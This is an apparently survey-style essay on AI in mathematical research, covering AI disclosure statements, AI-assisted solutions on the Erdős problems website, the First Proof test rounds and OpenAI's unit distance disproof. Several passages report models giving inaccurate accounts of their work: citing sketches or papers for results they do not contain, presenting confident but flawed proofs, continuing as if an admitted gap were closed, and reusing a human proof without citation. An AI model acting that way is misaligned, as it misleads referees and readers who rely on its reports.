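There is some experimental evidence that the penalty is real. Li (2026), in *AI Disclosure Without Protection*, cites a controlled experiment in which readers gave the same text lower average ratings, and their ratings varied more, when they were told that AI had helped with it. Both effects were strongest when AI had generated content rather than made minor edits. The experiment tested judgements of writing, and a referee deciding whether a lemma is true may be less easily swayed. But an impression that the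 author did little of the work could still harm a paper when editors judge the importance of its result.

Li examined 15 policy documents from ten publishers, conferences and other bodies to see whether they protect authors who disclose AI use. All ten have rules for authors, but only the publisher Wiley states that using AI to prepare a manuscript is not a ground for rejection. This statement is in Wiley's guidance for authors, which a referee may never see. None of the ten tells referees how to interpret an AI statement or offers authors a specific way to complain if one has counted against their paper. Springer Nature is among the nine that offer no protection, which matters for mathematicians because Springer's journals will soon require AI statements.

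Li wants referees' guidelines to say that declared AI use, at any level, is not in itself a reason to reject a paper or lower its score. A referee would need a specific concern about the work. That seems right for mathematics, as long as referees can still read a model's lemma more closely than the rest of the paper. An AI statement helps referees mainly by showing them where to read closely, and an author with a correct proof has little to fear from that.

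### Kretschmer's case for compulsory disclosure

Kretschmer wants journals and conferences to require detailed AI disclosures, and wants authors to treat them as part of the research rather than as a chore. He points out that mathematicians have rarely had to think about research ethics beyond ownership and attribution, because they do not experiment on people or animals and their use of proofs spared them the replication failures that damaged psychology and medicine. He thinks language models may change this, and that authors in doubt should give more detail than readers strictly need.

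His experience on the SODA committee supports the argument. SODA's deadline coincided with the public release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 model. The committee is required to read only the abstract, the references and the first ten pages of a submission, and reads the rest at its discretion. The submissions were also anonymous, so a referee couldn't use an author's record to decide how much to trust the later pages. If a statement had disclosed that a model wrote the proofs in the second half, the referee would have known to look there.

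The worst offenders may lie about using AI, and evidence from other sciences gives little reason to expect much from disclosure rules alone. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed* (2026) reported on a Peking University study of more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. Only 76, about 0.1 per cent, disclosed the use of AI writing tools, although 70 per cent of journals had clear rules on disclosure. Among papers that the researchers suspected of using such tools, one in 40 disclosed it. The Scientist reported an analysis of more than a million papers in which suspected AI text was about as common in journals with AI policies as in journals without them. The method could not distinguish a polished translation from a fully generated paper, so some of the suspected papers may have involved no AI use that needed declaring.

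Kretschmer doesn't claim that disclosure will solve every problem. A rule stricter than SODA's could require a statement from every author, as the *Annals of Mathematics* already does. An author who wanted to hide a model's help would then have to write something false, which is more serious than leaving something out and gives an editor clearer grounds for a penalty.

Wick's essay appeals for voluntary disclosure, but its reasoning arguably better supports a requirement. If authors stay silent because each is waiting for the others, a rule that applies to everyone removes the reason to wait. The rule would work best with the protection that Li proposes, since otherwise it would expose honest authors to prejudiced referees without affecting dishonest ones.

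### What a good statement contains

De Bie advises authors to treat an AI statement rather like the methods section of a scientific paper. He says those who used AI for the mathematics should name the model, specify which section, theorem or lemma it helped with, and state whether they used it to explore ideas, prove something or review a proof. They should always disclose money from an AI company or priority access to its models. He also recommends mentioning AI help with language, though he accepts that many rules don't require it.

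He singles out "proofreading" as a word that can mislead. Suppose a paper says only this:

> AI was used for proofreading.

The model may have corrected the commas, or it may have found a hole in the main proof and filled it. An invented example of a better statement might read:

> We used GPT-5.6 Sol to look for mathematical errors in a complete draft. It found that our proof of Lemma 3.2 divided by a quantity that can be zero, and it suggested a separate argument for that case. We checked the argument and rewrote it as the last paragraph of the proof. We also used the model to correct the English in the introduction. We used no AI elsewhere, and no AI company funded this work or gave us special access.

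A referee now knows to check the last paragraph of one proof carefully. Other readers can see that the lemma and the plan of the paper came from the authors, which addresses the misunderstanding that Wick's colleagues fear. The statement also separates correcting the English from correcting the proof, as Wick recommends. If the model had supplied the whole lemma, the authors should also have said where they searched for an earlier source, in line with the Leiden Declaration.

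Kretschmer states in his essay that he used GPT-5.6 Sol to find and check facts, including examples of computer use in mathematics before language models and legal precedents on reasoning under uncertainty. He also used it to recall words when he knew only their meanings, and to help with the bibliography. He did all the writing himself. From this, a sceptical reader would know to check the historical examples and the references first.

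Long papers with many AI contributions need a more systematic way to disclose them. *mathAIdisclose*, a 2026 package by Maximilian Kaipel for the typesetting system LaTeX, lets authors attach a disclosure to a particular lemma, theorem or definition. The package, available on CTAN, prints the disclosures as footnotes or collects them at the end of the paper. Because it uses LaTeX's cross-references, each disclosure should still point to the right result when the numbering changes.

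De Bie found that some authors who used no AI needed convincing that a statement was necessary, even though theirs is the easiest to write. His own count is a good argument for including one, because when these authors say nothing, readers can't distinguish them from authors who used AI and didn't disclose it.

Some authors who replied to De Bie refuse to name the model they used. One referred him to a long footnote in an August preprint. There are reasonable arguments for leaving the name out. Whether a proof is correct doesn't depend on which model helped to find it, and naming the model gives the company free advertising. The name may also be of little use to a reader who wants to repeat the work, since companies change and withdraw their models.

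arXiv says it asks about tools because they can produce errors, so it helps to know which ones an author used. If a model later turns out to make a particular kind of mistake, readers will want to find the papers that relied on it. Readers also find it harder to judge whether a company that gave the authors special access had an interest in the result when the model isn't named. Even so, an author who leaves out the model's name but says which lemma it helped with has been fairly helpful.

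## The Erdős problems website: a public record of who did what

An AI statement contains only what the authors choose to report, and readers can rarely check it. People work more openly on erdosproblems.com, which collects the problems of the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. They post proofs as comments under each problem, sometimes with a link to the conversation with the model, and others question who should get credit in the same thread. Partly for this reason, the site became the first place where mathematicians systematically recorded what AI had contributed.

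### From a list of problems to a record

Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of questions across his papers and letters and offered cash prizes for some of them. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, found it hard to keep track of which were still open. In early 2023 he began listing them for his own use and put the list online, as Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* recounts. Bloom worked out the most sensible version of any question Erdős had stated vaguely. The site now has 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*.

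In August 2025 Bloom added a comments section, which attracted people from outside universities. One of them was Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer-service company and had almost completed a master's degree in mathematics a decade earlier. In November he posted progress he had made on problem 1102 without AI. Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, perhaps the best-known living mathematician, replied the same day that the argument had a flaw, but van Doorn convinced him that it didn't.

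The comments preserve the history of a solution, and Bloom credits people under the relevant problem even for spotting a typo. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math* notes that a solution to one of the more obscure problems is seldom worth submitting to a journal, so journals would rarely have kept such a history. The problems also suited language models, since most are in number theory, combinatorics and graph theory, where the models did better than in other areas. They range from curiosities to central questions, which gave AI companies a ready-made test at every level of difficulty.

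### The claim of October 2025

In October 2025, Mehtaab Sawhney, a mathematician at Columbia University, thought that problem 339 looked too easy to still be open. He asked ChatGPT about it and got a reference to a published solution. Sawhney then contacted Mark Sellke, a mathematician on leave at OpenAI, and together they used ChatGPT to find old solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another eleven.

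The claim became stronger as other people at OpenAI repeated it. Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, then announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". On his site, "open" means only that he doesn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found papers he had missed. The Decoder reported that the researchers admitted their mistake and that most of the posts disappeared.

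Some of the confusion came from the phrase "found solutions", which could mean that GPT-5 had located a proof or that it had devised one. If it had only located a proof, the credit belongs to whoever wrote the paper containing it. Searching for existing proofs was still useful. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper solved problem 1089 without mentioning it, and nobody made the connection until Google's model Gemini found the remark. By February 2026, AI tools had helped get about 100 problems marked as solved, mostly through literature searches.

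The episode established a norm of searching the literature before claiming that an AI has solved a problem. Bloom's site also advises anyone starting work on a problem to search the literature, and warns them not to assume that an "unsolved" problem really is unsolved. The norm took time to become a habit. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, posted a proof of problem 333 that he and his friend Liam Price had obtained from a model. They believed it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper. Barreto admitted the mistake, his second of this kind, and asked everyone on the site to put more effort into literature searches.

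### The wiki and its counts

Tao started a community wiki, "AI contributions to Erdős problems", which sorts results by what the AI did. The survey *From Solvers to Research* (2026) counted its entries. The wiki's latest data are from June 30, 2026, and by early September it carried a notice that it was no longer updated.

| Category | What it covers | Problems | Entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI standalone | No significant human part, no comparable literature found | 57 | 61 |
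| AI alongside literature | No significant human part, comparable literature found afterwards | 24 | 25 |
| AI building on literature | No significant human part, comparable literature known beforehand | 37 | 38 |
| Human–AI collaboration | Significant human part | 116 | 132 |
| Literature search | AI-assisted search for earlier work | 77 | 84 |
| Formalization | A formal version of a proof or result | 184 | 185 |
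| Rewriting | Help with the exposition | 9 | 10 |
| Computation | Help with calculations | 3 | 3 |

These figures show why the literature search matters. In 86 entries, an AI produced a result with little human help and nobody knew of comparable literature beforehand. Somebody later found such literature for 25 of them (29 per cent). It could still turn up for some of the other 61, since a search can easily miss a paper that never mentions Erdős.

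The wiki doesn't record how many problems people tried, so its counts are not success rates. Its entries include partial, incorrect and unverified results, and one problem can appear in several categories. A problem may have stayed open because hardly anyone had looked at it, so its age is a poor guide to its difficulty. The wiki gives no threshold for a "significant" human contribution, so whoever edits the entry decides.

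Google DeepMind's study of the site, published in January 2026, gives a better idea of how often AI solutions fail. Its researchers ran Gemini on 700 problems that the site listed as open. Of the 200 candidate solutions that they marked as correct or incorrect, only 13 (6.5 per cent) were "meaningfully correct", according to *LeanMarathon* (2026). *From Solvers to Research* classes five of the 13 as apparently new and eight as already in the literature, while Quanta Magazine gives four and nine. Neither explains the difference, but it would arise if someone had found an earlier proof of one of the five.

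### Problem 367, step by step

Three people and two AI tools contributed to the answer to problem 367, according to Tao's account, which dwohnitmok summarises in *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

1. Van Doorn proposed a disproof, an argument that the answer Erdős had hoped for is wrong. It depended on a key identity, an equation that has to hold in every case.
2. Tao gave the identity to Gemini Deep Think, a version of Google's model that works on a problem for longer, and the model proved it.
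3. Boris Alexeev used Aristotle, a tool from the company Harmonic that writes Lean proofs, to formalize the argument.

Van Doorn had the idea for the disproof, so by custom he would be an author of any paper about it. A good AI statement would say that Gemini was used for the identity and Aristotle for the formalization. It is harder to decide how to credit Tao and Alexeev, who each used a tool on someone else's argument. That might earn an acknowledgement or authorship, depending on how much judgement the work took. Tao's account shows that the disproof was van Doorn's idea, which an alphabetical author list would not, and it didn't require anyone to agree on a list of authors first.

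Even the people involved can lose track of what each tool did. *Optimal bounds for an Erdős problem on matching integers to distinct multiples* (2026) started from a draft proof by ChatGPT, which its authors formalized in Lean with Aristotle. They then noticed a gap in the draft, which confused them because Lean had accepted the proof. ChatGPT's rule for one step sometimes sent two different inputs to the same output, which the proof didn't allow. When they translated the Lean code back into ordinary mathematics, they found that Aristotle had replaced the faulty rule with one that worked. The published proof uses Aristotle's rule and explains where it came from. Without this check, the authors might have published a faulty proof alongside a correct formal one and credited the step to the wrong tool.

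### Problem 728 and the word "autonomous"

Ten days after the mistake over problem 333, Barreto announced a proof of problem 728. It concerns factorials, where n! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n. The problem asks how far a + b can exceed n when a! × b! divides n! × (a + b − n)!, under conditions that exclude trivial examples. For infinitely many n, a + b can exceed n by about any fixed multiple of the logarithm of n.

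*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (Sothanaphan, 2026) records the events day by day. On January 4, 2026, Barreto posted a Lean proof that Aristotle had written from an informal argument by GPT-5.2 Pro. The site's statement of the problem was vague, and the forum decided he had solved only one reading of it. The next day Barreto asked GPT-5.2 Pro whether its argument could handle the version the forum now took to be the real problem. The reply was yes, and by January 6 Aristotle had produced a formal proof of that version.

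Some participants thought the second proof relied on a mathematical observation by a human, which would have meant the AI had not solved the problem alone. Barreto explained that he hadn't given the model any such observation, and Tao vouched that the result was autonomous. A user called KoishiChan, who had often found old solutions to problems that people thought AI had solved, searched the literature and found none. Alexeev ran Aristotle again to simplify the proof. Nat Sothanaphan, a software engineer, then worked with ChatGPT to turn the Lean code into a readable paper, checked it by hand and published links to the conversations.

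Lean could check whether the proof was correct, but people on the forum had to decide whether it answered Erdős's question and whether a human had supplied an idea. "Autonomous" here means that no human contributed to the mathematics of the proof. Barreto still chose the problem, passed the argument from one system to the other and came back with the corrected question he got from the forum.

On January 11, Carl Pomerance, whose earlier paper uses a similar method, told the forum that he could probably get a similar result by modifying his old argument, with a lemma identical to one in the AI proof. He wrote this up as a note, and one of its results was slightly stronger than what Sothanaphan had at that point. So the literature came close to the theorem but did not contain it. Sothanaphan's paper credits Pomerance's earlier work and describes the differences.

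### Problem 1196

Price's solution to problem 1196 in April 2026 attracted much more attention. A set of whole numbers is primitive if no number in it divides another, as in {2, 5, 9, 21}. The problem concerns the sum of 1/(n log n) over every number n in a primitive set, where log is the natural logarithm. Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi conjectured that if every number in the set is large, this sum can be at most slightly more than 1. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford University had lowered the upper bound to about 1.399.

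Tao (2026), in *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains*, explains the new method as a random walk that moves from a number to one of its divisors. Each step divides the current number n by a prime power that divides it, choosing each power of a prime p with probability log p / log n. From 12, for example, the walk has a 28 per cent chance of dividing by 2 to reach 6, a 28 per cent chance of dividing by 4 to reach 3, and a 44 per cent chance of dividing by 3 to reach 4.

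Every number on the walk divides all the numbers before it, so the walk can visit a primitive set at most once. With a suitable starting point, the probability that it visits a large number n is very close to 1/(n log n). The sum of these probabilities over the set is the average number of visits, which can't exceed 1. This proves the conjecture, apart from an error that shrinks as the numbers in the set grow.

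Earlier papers had implicitly used a different walk, which always divides by the largest prime factor and gives a weaker limit. Unlike problem 728, problem 1196 was known to many specialists, and nobody has found a paper that already used the new walk to solve it. The method also settled several other open conjectures about primitive sets. Tao distinguishes generating and verifying a proof from digesting it. AI made the first two very quick in this case, but digesting the proof still took experts weeks. Eight people, including Price, Barreto, Lichtman, Alexeev and Tao, wrote the paper that digests it.

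### Credit for the person who prompts

Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem* reported that Price was 23 and had no advanced training in mathematics. He got the proof from GPT-5.4 Pro with a single prompt, which Physics World says contained only the problem statement. The model took about 80 minutes to find the proof and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

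Bloom writes in *Erdős Problem #1196* that GPT-5.4 Pro solved the problem, and adds in brackets that Price prompted it. Journals reserve authorship for humans, but on the website a model can get credit for a proof without anyone having to claim that the model is responsible for the paper.

It is less clear how much credit Price deserves. Tao wondered whether the model had been lucky, because people run models on Erdős problems thousands of times and mostly report the successes. He asked for repeat runs without internet access, announced in advance and with failures reported too. Arb Research, a research firm, sent him ten runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on the problem, with the model asked not to search the internet. Eight runs produced a claimed proof, and the other two produced only an assessment that the conjecture was plausible. Tao read them quickly and did not check every step, but they make luck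 an unlikely explanation.

They also suggest that the success did not depend on Price's prompt. He was the first to try this problem with this model and post a successful result where experts would read it. That deserves some credit, and "prompted by Price" seems an accurate way to give it. Prompting took more skill a few months earlier. Barreto and Price had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress if they told it that a problem was unsolved, so they learned to present problems as easier than they were. Price also had a fresh copy of the chatbot check each proof for errors, and repeated this until the proof seemed to work.

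Price says he doesn't know enough mathematics to check the final proofs himself, so he relies on mathematicians whom Barreto helps him find. This is in tension with arXiv's rule that everyone who signs a paper is responsible for all of it. Coauthors from different specialities already trust one another's sections to some extent, but each can usually vouch for a part. Van Doorn, by contrast, understands, simplifies and generalizes what the models give him, but he told Quanta Magazine that many of his recent papers "should be mostly credited to AI".

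The rules for prize money are stricter than the site's rules for credit. The Combinatorics Foundation, which now pays Erdős's prizes, requires a solution to be published in a reputable journal first, so an AI proof that appears only in a comment doesn't qualify.

Until OpenAI disproved the unit distance conjecture, also an Erdős problem, in May 2026, most of the new results came from hobbyists and undergraduates using publicly available models, which surprised Bloom. Some regular contributors now have ties to AI companies. Barreto told the forum in April that he would soon join OpenAI, which is relevant when he describes what an OpenAI model did.

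### Where a model's ideas came from

The thread on problem 1196 links to the conversation in which GPT-5.4 Pro produced its proof. The conversation includes a summary of the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text a model generates before its answer. Tao read the summary and found many dead ends, including a search for counterexamples, but no mention of the weights log p that determine the steps of the walk. Another user asked the model to audit its own reasoning. Tao found the audit somewhat helpful, but the origin of the key idea remained "frustratingly opaque".

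The ten repeat runs give better evidence of where the idea came from. Almost all of them used a random chain of divisors, and many of the outputs named this the "Lubell method", after a mathematician who had used such chains to prove a classic result in combinatorics. None highlighted the particular walk in Price's proof, so the approach probably wasn't copied from the published solution. The general approach was therefore old, but specialists in primitive sets had not used it in this way. Mathematicians can cite Lubell for it without knowing how the model arrived at it.

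It is harder to find out whether a model saw a closely related proof in training. After Harmonic's proof of problem 124 in November 2025, TongKe Xue asked in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive (2025) whether there was a way to measure how close it was to the nearest proof in the training data, which AI companies keep private. The answer would help show whether the proof should cite an earlier paper. Bloom's benchmark paper with Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Erdős*, warns that even experts may need time to distinguish a significant new idea from repackaged work. A literature search can support a claim of novelty but, as Sothanaphan says of problem 728, it can't prove that no earlier solution exists. OpenAI could search its training data for one, but outsiders can search only public sources.

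## First Proof: testing AI proofs on unpublished problems

In February 2026, eleven mathematicians, including the Fields medallist Martin Hairer, posed ten questions from their own research to test AI models, in an experiment they called First Proof. They had already answered the questions but had never made the answers public. One of the mathematicians, Daniel Spielman of Yale, told Scientific American that almost all papers about people using language models came from the companies that make the models, and that the papers read a bit like advertising.

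### The rules of the first round

The team posted the questions with encrypted answers on February 5 and released the answers on February 13. Each proof was about five pages or less (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, *First Proof*, 2026). Most of the questions came from lemmas, which are smaller results used to prove a larger theorem.

Spielman's question was about networks in which every node is given a number. Each connection contributes the square of the difference between the numbers at its two ends to a total for the network. A set of nodes is ε-light if the connections inside it contribute at most a fraction ε of that total, whatever the numbers are. Spielman asked whether there is a positive constant c such that, for every ε between 0 and 1, every network has an ε-light set containing at least a fraction cε of its nodes.

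In a 2026 lecture that *FrontierMath Erdős* summarises, Tao listed what announcements of AI proofs tend to leave unclear: how many attempts failed, what they cost, how much people helped and how much of the answer was already in the literature. First Proof dealt with failed attempts by fixing the list of ten questions in advance, so if someone reported five successes, readers would know there were five other questions. To keep the answers out of training data, the authors had never posted them online or presented them in talks. Encryption stopped contestants from reading the answers early and showed afterwards that the authors had not changed them. Models could search the web, as they would in normal use.

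The rules also banned human mathematical input, but the team had no way to enforce this. It asked participants for complete transcripts of their conversations with models but did not require them. It appointed no judges, so participants argued over the proofs in an online forum.

### Results in February 2026

On February 4 and 5, the team gave the questions to two of the best public models at the time, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro and Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Team members then commented on the best attempts at their own questions.

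| Question and author | What the author found |
|---|---|
| 1, Hairer | The model cited a brief sketch on Hairer's website as if it were a detailed proof |
| 2, Nelson | It reached the key point, then relied on a condition that never holds |
| 3, Williams | It gave a trivial construction that the question had ruled out |
| 4, Srivastava | It made a false claim and left out the end of the argument |
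| 5, Blumberg | It stated the right result but sketched or garbled parts of the proof |
| 6, Spielman | Gemini's proof ended vaguely, and GPT-5.2 Pro replied that it could not answer |
| 7, Weinberger | The proof relied on a false lemma |
| 8, Abouzaid | The proof had a gap that would take long calculations to repair |
| 9, Kileel | Essentially correct, by a different argument from the author's |
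| 10, Kolda | Correct, with a more efficient method than the author's |

The models produced a confident proof for every question, but only those for the last two questions were correct, as Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reported on February 14. Some of the errors were hard to locate. Mohammed Abouzaid of Stanford could tell that the proof for question 8, about smoothing a surface made of flat faces, must have a gap, because it never checked that its choices at different corners and edges were compatible. Finding the faulty step in one version took a careful reading. The model had assumed that the areas around the edges could be kept apart from those around the corners, although every edge ends at a corner.

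OpenAI and Google did better with systems that were not public. On February 14, OpenAI's chief scientist thought that six of the company's ten proofs had a high chance of being correct. That same day, mathematicians pointed to possible holes in at least one of the six. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) later withdrew the claim for question 2, which left questions 4, 5, 6, 9 and 10. Google DeepMind's Aletheia seemed to have solved six questions, but experts still disagreed about one of them in mid-March, according to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. Between them, the two companies had solved at most eight questions, some perhaps only partially. Outside groups that linked public models to catch one another's mistakes solved just one question beyond the team's two.

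OpenAI's model had human help in earning its score. OpenAI staff had spent a week working with "expert feedback" from mathematicians, and The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* described the prompting as rule-breaking. Google said nobody had intervened in its system's work, but the First Proof team could not verify this.

Nobody counted how many submissions looked right at first or recorded how long each took to check, so the first round gives no reliable error rate. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, who was not on the team, estimated that the models had solved about eight problems and produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". He found proofs that overstated a published result or had a crucial mistake buried in a tedious calculation. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the team found some solutions nearly impossible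 to check.

Checking the proofs with another model was difficult. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) examines an invalid Aletheia proof for question 7 with a well-hidden error. GPT-5.4 struggled to refute the proof precisely and could easily be distracted by an assumption that specialists take for granted. The researchers shortened the text and stated the assumption explicitly before testing whether their checker could find the real error.

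### The second round, June 2026

The team set up a non-profit foundation and made the next round much stricter (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026, *First Proof Second Batch*). Between May 28 and June 1 they ran every system themselves, with a 24-hour limit and no human input after the start. They accepted only public models and harnesses (programs that call such models repeatedly and check their work). They published the code, logs, costs and referee reports, whatever the result.

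Mathematicians who contributed problems could discuss them only with models whose providers kept no data. They also agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September. The first round had no funding, but the second received unrestricted donations from OpenAI and Anthropic, even though it tested an OpenAI model. The donations are less worrying because the referees knew each submission only by a random animal name.

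Thirty specialists graded 39 submissions, and each submission had two or three referees. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. If a proof had a mathematical gap, the referees decided whether they would trust a competent mathematician to fix it without checking the correction themselves. If they would not, the proof needed at least major revisions.

Seventeen submissions passed, three needed major revisions and 19 were rejected. Between them, the systems solved seven of the ten problems. ProofCouncil, a harness from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, solved six and probably missed a seventh because of errors in OpenAI's service. Its proof for problem 5, about an equation for heat flow with random noise, was new and proved slightly more than the human one did. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA each solved five. Momus, from Princeton, solved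 one after technical faults had corrupted part of its run.

No humans took the test, although *Nature* ran the headline *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026). The organisers chose only problems that people had already solved, in one case after four or five months of work, which guarantees humans a perfect score. The organisers had also tried the problems on several public models in April, and none solved any of the final ten. Because of this selection, the models would probably do better on a typical lemma.

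### Convincing errors and the cost of finding them

In five of the 22 failed submissions, the system acknowledged that its proof was incomplete, although one of the five then continued as if it were complete. Readers would have to detect up to 17 failures themselves, the same as the number of proofs that passed.

The referees noticed that AI proofs often explained routine steps in meticulous detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's proof for problem 4 attributed a theorem to an earlier paper by Larry Guth, who had set the problem. The theorem was essentially the statement the model had to prove, and Guth's paper does not contain it. All three referees caught this. The same model's proof for problem 5 had a subtler error that a non-expert would have struggled to find. The proof assumed that a published result holds everywhere, when it holds only almost everywhere,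 and that difference was the main difficulty of the problem.

Greiffenhagen found that most referees go straight to the hard step, which puts them in a good position to catch such errors. But they also need to open the cited papers, which they might not do for an author they trust.

The referees met for two days at Harvard. If all thirty worked on both days, they spent about 60 working days on 39 submissions, or a day and a half on each. With two or three referees per submission, each referee would have spent less than the eight to ten hours that Greiffenhagen's interviewees estimated for an ordinary paper. So these AI proofs were not unusually slow to check, at least for specialists who had a human proof to compare them with and no more than 12 pages to read. But AI proofs are much easier to produce than to check. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's ten solutions cost $117, or less than $12 each, while the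 organisers needed several rounds of invitations to find three referees per problem. They had asked for proofs in ordinary prose, which a proof assistant's kernel cannot check.

### Why originality was harder to judge

A referee can usually settle whether a proof is correct by following every step, but judging its originality requires knowing the rest of the literature and deciding how close a resemblance counts. "Nothing in math is totally without precedent," Litt told Scientific American. Tamara Kolda thought the model's answer to question 10 was better than her own, but then she searched the web for a few technical terms and found the main idea in an older paper. She couldn't be sure that this was the only source. Question 9 was a variant of a theorem that Joe Kileel had helped publish in 2024. An unpublished answer can therefore still closely resemble work in the training data.

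For the second round, the problem authors wrote down in advance what was new in their proofs and how hard they thought the problems were. Richard Schwartz of Brown University based problem 2 on his published theorem that a paper Möbius band, a strip whose ends are joined after a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. He changed the setting so that a model could not simply quote his result. He wrote that he would be "wildly impressed" by a correct solution that did not resemble his own.

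Three systems solved the problem by adapting his proof. Two of them did not cite his paper, although they kept his labels T, B, D and H. The organisers say that if a human had submitted such a proof, a journal would have flagged it for plagiarism. All three solutions still passed, because the referees had instructions not to rate a comprehensible, correct proof below "minor revisions", however poor its citations. June's scores therefore measure correctness and give almost no information about attribution.

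Evidence that a system used a particular source is rarely as clear as copied labels. On problem 1, referees suspected that two systems had used a paper by the mathematician Turetsky without citing it. They could point to a similar argument and to keywords shared by the problem and the paper's title, but they couldn't establish whether the systems had used the paper.

### The third round, October 2026

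June's scores were out of date by October. First Proof tested five systems on ten new problems between October 2 and 5. Thirty experts graded the answers on October 8 and 9, this time scoring correctness, exposition and attribution separately. First Proof (2026) reports that each problem was solved by at least one system. Only four of the ten solutions from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had adequate citations, compared with seven of ProofCouncil's.

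Systems could now lose points for wrong answers, which gave them a reason to withhold doubtful proofs. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that correctness scores ran from −1 to 1 and that an answer needed at least 0.5 to count as correct. Siege, Anthropic's set of proof-writing instructions for Claude Opus 5.5, declined five of the ten problems. Only three of the five answers it gave were correct, so experts still needed to check its proofs even though it had withheld half its answers.

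The table gives the scores from all three rounds. The problems and the marking changed between rounds, so small differences mean little.

| Tested in 2026 | System | Correct | Cost of run |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 4–5 | GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, best attempts | 2 of 10 | Not given |
| February | OpenAI's unreleased model, with human help | About 5 of 10 | Not given |
| February | Google's Aletheia | About 6 of 10 | Not given |
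| May 28–June 1 | ProofCouncil | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| May 28–June 1 | UCLA harness | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
| May 28–June 1 | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| May 28–June 1 | Momus | 1 of 10 | About $1,014 |
| October 2–5 | ProofCouncil | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
| October 2–5 | GPT-6 Astra | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| October 2–5 | MerLean, an academic harness | 4 of 10 | Not given |
| October 2–5 | Siege | 3 of 10, with 5 declined | Not given |
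| October 2–5 | Humanize, using the downloadable model Kimi K3 | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

OpenAI's public model gave five faulty answers out of ten in June and three in October. Its proofs are therefore less likely to contain a serious error than before, but readers still can't safely skip checking them. Ten answers also cost less than a third as much as in June, while First Proof still needed thirty experts for two days to grade the round.

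## OpenAI's results of May and summer 2026: companion papers and missing citations

First Proof's organisers ran the systems themselves, but when a company announces a result from a model that nobody else can use, it alone decides what to publish and who checks the proof. OpenAI made two such announcements between May and August 2026. In May, outside mathematicians read the proof before OpenAI announced it and traced its ideas to earlier papers. In August, OpenAI relied mainly on Lean, and complaints about missing credit began within days.

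### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946 Erdős studied how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n. Erdős found that a finer grid does better. If neighbouring grid points are 1/5 apart, each point away from the edge has 12 others at distance exactly 1, because 5² equals 3² + 4² as well as 5² + 0². With a spacing of 1/65 it has 36. But a finer grid needs more points before most of them are far enough from the edge to have that many neighbours, so the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than n. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement does much better, meaning that for any fixed exponent above 1, the number of pairs stays below n to that power once n is large enough.

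OpenAI (2026) announced on May 20 that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's arrangements have at least n^(1+δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, soon showed that δ can be 0.014. Erdős had offered $500 for a proof or a disproof.

The disproof extends Erdős's own construction. His grid points are the Gaussian integers, numbers a + bi in which a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with larger systems called number fields. A simplified version appears in a companion paper by nine mathematicians, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). In outline, it works like this:

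1. Take a number field of high degree, which means that it takes many coordinates to describe. Choose it so that a fixed prime, such as 101, breaks up there into many factors that come in mirror-image pairs.
2. Combine factors from these pairs in every possible way. There are so many combinations that a large number must fall into the same class, and these yield many different numbers of length exactly 1.
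3. Collect the points of a suitably scaled grid in this field that lie within a bounded region. Adding a number of length 1 to one point often gives another point in the region, exactly one unit away.
4. Repeat this in fields of ever higher degree. In the right fields, the supply of numbers of length 1 outgrows all the losses, and the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

Most specialists had believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture. One of the nine, Jacob Tsimerman, had briefly looked for a counterexample in number fields at Boris Alexeev's suggestion. He kept the degree bounded because letting it grow is "a very scary dynamic" that often fails. Sawin explains that any single field gives Erdős's old bound again, so the calculation gives no reason to expect that changing the field would help.

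### What the companion paper supplied

Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney, both by then at OpenAI, asked Daniel Litt to check the proof because he knew the number theory involved. He was soon convinced. Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, writes that he lacks the background to assess that number theory in detail, so not all nine signatories checked the proof in full. He would still have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics* without hesitation. Another signatory, Victor Wang, thinks the checking went fairly smoothly because the argument fits into a few pages. People might have been less willing to work through a longer one.

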